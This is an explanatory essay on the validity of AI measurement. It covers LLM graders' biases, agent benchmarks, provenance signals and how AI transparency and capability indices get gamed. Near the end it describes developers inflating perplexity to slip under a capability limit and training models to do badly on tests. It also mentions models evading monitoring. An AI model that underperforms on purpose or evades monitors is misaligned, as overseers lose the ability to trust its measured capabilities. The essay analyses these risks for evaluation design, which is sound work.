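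Some systems also ask the grader for an overall mark, which may be only weakly related to the separate marks. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that a formula based on the separate marks could explain 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Calculating the total with a fixed formula avoids this problem, but if the grader bases every mark on one general impression, the weights will make almost no difference to the total.

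### How much the grader matters

The choice of grader can change a score more than the quality of the answer does. The 12 models Sunkavalli used as graders all correlated about equally well with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the most lenient model's average mark was 219 points higher than the strictest model's on a 1,000-point scale. On a set of English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

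This matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human marks but failed on one strict model's marks. Adjusting that model's marks with 100 human-graded essays cut the figure to 10%, but then 16% of the essays passed when they should have failed.

A new version of the same grader can also shift every score. Marks for the same essays fell by 133 points when the grader changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who changed graders between two tests could easily mistake this for a decline in quality. Having the same model mark an essay several times makes the average more stable but doesn't change how strict the model is.

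Details that should be irrelevant can affect the result. Two graders in *Reliability without Validity* gave nearly the same verdicts when tested again (reliability above 0.95), but the order of the answers influenced their choices (position bias above 0.10). *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels without changing their descriptions. After the marks were converted back, graders often agreed with their earlier marks less than when they repeated the task with the original rubric. Subject and language also matter. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between graders in Hindi ranged from 0.02 to 0.93.

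Adding more questions doesn't compensate for using a single grader. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives the highest reliability that one grader can reach, however many questions there are:

maximum reliability = σ²(systems) / [σ²(systems) + σ²(systems × grader)]

Scores vary partly because AI systems really differ and partly because a grader is biased toward some of them. If the variances from these two sources are 4 and 1, reliability can't exceed 0.8. Averaging two independent graders would halve the second variance and raise the limit to 0.89.

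The paper estimates that graders introduce enough noise to hide differences of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, depending on the benchmark. The median published improvement was only 0.28 points, so many of these gains may have come from the choice of grader.

### When errors build up over several stages

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have more places for errors to enter. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, considers three stages: choosing the tasks, simulating the people the agent deals with, and judging the result. Each stage has a validity V between 0 and 1, and Caban proposes that the validity of the whole test is at most their product:

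V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42), so more than half is lost even though no single stage loses more than 30%.

An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the test's retail tasks, success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Of 55 papers that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

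Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It is exact in one case, when the three numbers are correlations and each stage adds independent error to the previous stage's result. A final correlation of 0.42 would then mean that real ability explains only 18% of the variation in scores. But Caban's three numbers measure different things: the share of sound tasks, the match between simulated and real users, and the agreement between graders. Multiplying them gives a composite index whose meaning is unclear. Errors can also cancel out, for example if simulated customers make the tasks too hard and a lenient grader makes up for it.

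The formula is difficult to use with the available figures. For τ-bench, Caban estimates V₁ at 0.62 and V₂ at 0.88 for speakers of standard American English. V₁ comes from the airline tasks and V₂ from the retail tasks, so their product of 0.55 describes neither set. Caban does not calculate a total for any benchmark because V₃ is missing. Three of the four benchmarks use a fixed rule as the grader, which always gives the same output the same score but can still be wrong. For example, a program that looks for the word "Paris" will accept an answer that denies Paris is the capital of France.

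The general warning still holds, because careful grading cannot make up for badly chosen tasks. Running some of the same tasks with real users, as Caban advises, is a more direct test than multiplying estimates for each stage.

### Where a piece of content came from

People may also want a score for whether an image or a recording is genuine. Its provenance is where it came from and how it has been altered. The main technical standard for documenting provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which a group of technology companies founded in 2021. Its Content Credentials are a signed record of how a file was made and edited. The record includes a hash, a code calculated from the file's contents. If the contents change, they no longer match the hash.

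*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) distinguishes three possible results of checking the credentials:

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials present, hash matches | The file has not changed since someone signed it | Whether the record is complete and the content is true |
| Credentials present, hash doesn't match | The file and its record no longer belong together | Whether the change was harmless |
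| No credentials | Very little | Whether the file ever had any |

Watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content, add five more possible results. For example, software may detect a watermark while the credentials it should lead to are missing from the registry.

These results measure different things. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that credentials describe a file's history and do not prove that it represents real events truthfully. A photo of a flood can have valid credentials and a caption that names the wrong country. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) notes that a detector instead estimates whether someone may have used AI.

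The signals can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) shows that an image can carry validly signed credentials that omit its AI origin and a watermark that reveals it. The standard does not require the credentials to disclose that origin. If a trust score averaged 100 for the credentials and 0 for the watermark, the result of 50 would look like mild uncertainty and hide the most useful fact, that the two conflict.

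*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) describes marking methods as complementary, partly because compressing or converting a file can strip its metadata, but leaves how to combine them to further research. A limited literature search found no validated scheme that merges signed metadata, watermarks and detector results into one trust score. To validate one, researchers would have to test it on files of known origin and check, for instance, that about 80% of the files with a score of 80 are genuine.

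### Combining the evidence as a probability

Probability theory offers a way to combine such signals into a number with a clear meaning. Suppose one in five of the images that reach a newsroom is AI-made, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A detector flags one of them. If it flags 80% of AI images and 16% of others, its likelihood ratio is 80/16 = 5, so a flag is five times as common among AI images. The image also has no credentials. If 99% of AI images and 90% of others lack them, the ratio is only 99/90 = 1.1, because credentials are rare in both groups.

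If the two signals are independent, the odds that the image is AI-made are 1/4 × 5 × 1.1 = 1.375, which is a probability of 1.375 / 2.375, or about 58%. The detector alone would give 56%, so the missing credentials add only about two percentage points.

Suppose a trust score from 0 to 100 is the average of a detector score and a credentials score. The detector score is 20 if the detector flags the image and 80 if it doesn't, and missing credentials count as 0. The flagged image has no credentials, so its trust score is 10, although there is a 42% chance that it is not AI-made. An image without a flag or credentials gets 40, although the chance that it is not AI-made is about 94%. Neither trust score is a probability, and a score of 40 would make most ordinary photos look suspicious.

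The score is faulty because it adds the wrong quantities. A sum can work if its parts are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. The detector's flag then contributes 1.61 and the missing credentials 0.10, so the flag counts about 17 times as much. Equal weights would be badly wrong here, and the right weights come from data on how common each signal is.

This method requires someone to measure the ratios on images like the ones in question, and multiplying them counts some evidence twice if the signals are related. For example, a social network that compresses photos might strip out their credentials and also cause the detector to flag more genuine ones. The resulting probability also depends on the prior odds. If only one image in 100 is AI-made, the same two signals give a probability of about 5% instead of 58%, so a fixed score attached to the file could not be right in both settings.

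## What happens when an index is published and used

An index can pass every test before publication and become less valid afterwards, because the companies it scores read the questions. They can see which points they missed and which would be easiest to gain. A company's score can then rise because it has improved, because it has improved only on paper, or because someone has persuaded the index's makers to change the result.

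### Why the cheapest points come first

Suppose 20 of 100 AI companies are careful about safety. Before an index exists, 16 of the careful companies and 8 of the other 80 publish a safety policy, so a company with a policy has a 67% chance of being careful (16/24). An index then starts giving points for policies. All 20 careful companies now publish one, but so do 48 of the others, and the chance that a company with a policy is careful falls to 29% (20/68). The average score has gone up although no company has become more or less careful, and a policy is now much weaker evidence that a company is careful.

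Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control, which economists call Goodhart's law. It does the most damage to reflective indicators, which are symptoms of the quality being measured. A company can copy a policy that was a symptom of care without taking the care. Formative indicators are less vulnerable because they make up the quality itself. In a formative index of transparency, for example, publishing a fact makes a company more transparent whatever its motive.

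Even then, companies will first improve whatever is easiest to improve. In the toy table, company C's weakness is testing, where it scores 40, but it could raise its mean from 61.7 to 70 without changing its testing, by increasing its disclosure score from 75 to 100.

### Did the transparency index make companies more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives the best evidence on how AI companies react to being scored. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues found that each developer disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this new information accounted for roughly half of their points.

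Much of the new information concerned data labour, computing power and usage policies, and some of it took very little effort to provide, such as a statement that a company used no outside data labour. Companies made hardly any progress on giving outsiders access to training data or on evaluating safeguards, both of which require a company to give something up or do extra work. We would expect this pattern if companies start with the points that are easiest to earn.

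Some of the disclosures that took little effort were still useful. AI21 Labs reported that training its model had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Outsiders can use that figure even if the company published it only for the score. However, Wan and colleagues note that the company gave no such figure in 2025. An improvement that lasts for one edition may reflect the effort put into one report more than a change in how the company operates.

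In 2025, companies updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators each during scoring, and those that engaged more with the index team scored considerably higher. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in". The index may be working, since it gets companies to publish information, but it may also partly measure how many hours their staff spend on it.

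A company's efforts to raise its score on a transparency index sometimes make it more open and sometimes raise only the score. An employee who gets the company to publish its training compute gives the public new information, but one who only shows the scorers where to find an already public figure raises the score without making the company more open. Appeals also mostly push scores up, because companies have reason to contest points they missed but no reason to return points they didn't deserve.

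A comparison group would help separate the index's effect from everything else that changed. Bommasani and colleagues cite an example from facial recognition. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that three companies' systems performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A later audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that these disparities had shrunk considerably, while two systems that the first study hadn't covered showed disparities about as large as the original ones. Both studies measured how well the systems worked, so the companies couldn't have improved their results by publishing a better document.

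The same comparison is less encouraging for the transparency index. In 2024, the eight developers it had already scored averaged about 58 points, and the six newcomers about 57.5. If public scoring had made companies much more open, the first group should have been well ahead. The comparison can't rule out an effect, though, because the newcomers could also read the 2023 questions and all 14 developers had agreed to submit reports. It suggests that asking companies for information mattered more than having ranked them before.

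An index may also push companies only as far as the middle of the ranking. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked there in 2025, with between 31 and 46 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This is plausible, but five companies are too few to establish it. The three top-ranked companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand documentation regardless of the index.

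### The charge of transparency-washing

The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argued in *"Transparency Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021) that technology companies promote transparency to draw attention away from harder questions about their power. A high transparency score could serve the same purpose. Because the index scores disclosure and not conduct, a company could earn points by admitting to poor practices, then advertise its total as evidence of responsibility.

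Bommasani and colleagues argue that the index makes it easier for journalists, investors, customers and governments to put pressure on companies, gives companies concrete targets, and helps employees who already want to publish more. They admit that it is very hard to tell why a company changed its behaviour. They also ask policymakers to consider requiring disclosure where voluntary progress has been poor.

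The disclosures have value because the reports are public and people can use them against the companies that wrote them. This does less to address the worry about misleading totals, since someone has to read past the total and then act. There is some evidence that this happens. Bommasani and colleagues cite Lauren Kogen's 2022 study of Ranking Digital Rights, an index of 26 technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen examined the project's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clear influence. Interviews can provide better evidence of causes than a change in scores can, though people who have worked with an index may overstate its influence.

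### How Doing Business ended

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking, a much better-known index, failed because of pressure on its makers. It eventually covered 190 economies and scored them on measures such as the days it took to register a company, using answers from lawyers, accountants and other experts about a standard, imaginary firm.

Governments treated the ranking as a target. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered the Russian government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and Russia reached 28th in the 2020 edition. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Some of the reforms behind these gains were real, such as simpler company registration. But the index measured India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform counted in full if it applied in those two cities and not at all otherwise.

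The Doing Business scores also reflected the legal rules better than firms' experience. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the official times in Doing Business with those that managers reported in the World Bank's own surveys of firms, and found that the official times were a poor guide to the reported ones. Where governments enforce rules unevenly, one firm may get a permit in days while another waits for months, so shortening the legal procedure may make little difference to either.

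In August 2020, the World Bank paused the index after finding irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. It published corrected ranks that December:

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

A few small edits changed China's score by less than one point, but this moved China seven places because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close together. The wide intervals that Høyland and colleagues had found in 2009 were therefore a sign that the ranking was vulnerable to manipulation as well as noisy.

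The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the World Bank and reported in September 2021. It concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, and senior staff in the office of the president, Jim Yong Kim, had put pressure on the Doing Business team over China's result. At the time, the bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. The bank closed Doing Business the same month the report came out. Georgieva denied wrongdoing, and the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, reviewed the findings and kept her in office.

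Its successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice, as well as for ten topics such as taxation and labour, but does not combine them into an overall ranking. It also adds surveys of firms to the experts' answers, and the World Bank publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores.

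These changes address the main weaknesses of the old index. A government can't improve firms' answers just by rewriting a procedure, and there is no single overall rank to lobby for. However, surveying firms is slow and expensive, so B-READY updates those data only every three years in each country. Journalists can still average the published scores into their own ranking, and the World Bank still depends on the governments it scores.

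AI indices face similar conflicts of interest on a smaller scale, since index teams and AI companies often hire from the same pool. Kevin Klyman, one of the transparency index's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed the move and said that it had finalised the scores beforehand, that Klyman took no further part and that a colleague had independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

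### A proposed limit on AI capability

The pressure on a measure grows when something important depends on it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and comes from the model's loss:

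loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of a text, and so on up to token n. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. These must be losses, because perplexity can't be lower than 1. If they are per-token losses in natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to over 45%.

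A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

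Perplexity is a single measure, so it doesn't need explicit weights for coding and science as a composite index would. The choice of test text still weights them implicitly, because if half the text is code, code has half the influence on the result. As with a composite index, someone also has to show that perplexity measures the capability that matters, that it means the same thing at different companies, and that it will keep its meaning once companies have a reason to change their scores.

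There is a reasonable case for basing limits on perplexity rather than computing power. Limits on computing power miss efficiency improvements that let developers train better models with the same hardware. Perplexity captures at least those that improve pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

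Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
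|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5, whose loss was about 0.876, but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Some of o3's advantage may come from training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. But the difference is large enough to matter, because o3 leads GPT-4o by 22 points, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate of about 17 points a year on Epoch's scale.

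Kaplan concludes that a low loss indicates a likely minimum for what a model can do, not a maximum. That is a serious problem for a limit, which needs to rule out models that can do too much. The same problem appears in OpenAI's history. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the company's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they came out almost three years apart.

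### Comparing and gaming perplexity

Losses reported by different developers are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 250. One splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the developers would also have to test their models on the same text. Kaplan says that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because each company used its own data and units.

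Most companies want a high score on an index, but if a limit were based on that index, they would want their models to look weaker. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable in every other way.

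A developer could subtly raise its model's average loss by making it give one token in every 1,000 a probability of e^−50. The average would rise by about 50/1,000, or 0.05, which is nearly twice the difference between o3 and GPT-4.5. An auditor who could see the loss for each token could spot this, but might miss the same increase spread over many tokens.

A developer could also obey the limit honestly and put more work into reinforcement learning. Ivanov tried to estimate how much this would matter, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open-weight models overall. The result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on code,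 web text or other material, so the choice of text may matter less than some critics feared.

If the result applies to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not apply. None of the models' developers was under a limit, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably spend more on everything else. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile. But Kaplan thinks heavier reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour, and Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow capability growth while making the models less safe.

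Kaplan would still track loss but add a measure of capability after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than the headlines suggest. Keeping these measures separate would avoid the masking problem, since a model that evades its monitors shouldn't pass just because its loss is high. But the capability measure would probably be a composite index, and developers could try to lower that score too, for example by training a model to do badly on the tests.

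### What builders can do, and what it costs

Publishing separate scores beside the total, or instead of it, makes it harder to hide a weak area behind easy gains elsewhere. But thirteen separate scores attract less press coverage than a country's move from 142nd to 63rd, and that kind of coverage is what made governments care about Doing Business in the first place.

Builders can also keep some questions hidden and compare scores on them with scores on the public ones. If a company gains 20 points on the public questions and five on comparable hidden ones, most of the gain probably comes from preparing for the index. Hidden questions work well for capability tests, though they may leak once developers have run their models on them. They suit transparency indices less well, because part of the purpose of those indices is to show companies what to disclose, and a company can't appeal against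 a score on a question it hasn't seen. Drawing the questions at random also adds noise to the scores. If builders draw 100 questions from a bank of 200 and a company meets half of the 200, the draw alone gives its score a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Publishing the raw grades would let outsiders see which graders or indicators caused a change. For an index like Doing Business, builders should also publish a record of every correction, with the date and reason, so that an unexplained late edit stands out. But once the grades are public, companies may lobby individual graders, and local experts who criticise their own government may be at risk if someone identifies them. Replacing graders' names with code numbers reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, particularly in a small country with only a few experts on each subject.

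An independent auditor can examine evidence that builders can't publish. Kaplan wants outside auditors to work inside AI companies, where they could check measurements of unreleased models. This requires money, secure access and people with rare skills, and an auditor who depends on the company for future work may be reluctant to report bad news. The audit also needs to check the procedure itself, as well as whether staff followed it. An auditor who checked every entry in Doing Business might have caught the changes to China's data, but would still have approved official waiting times that bore little relation to how long firms waited.
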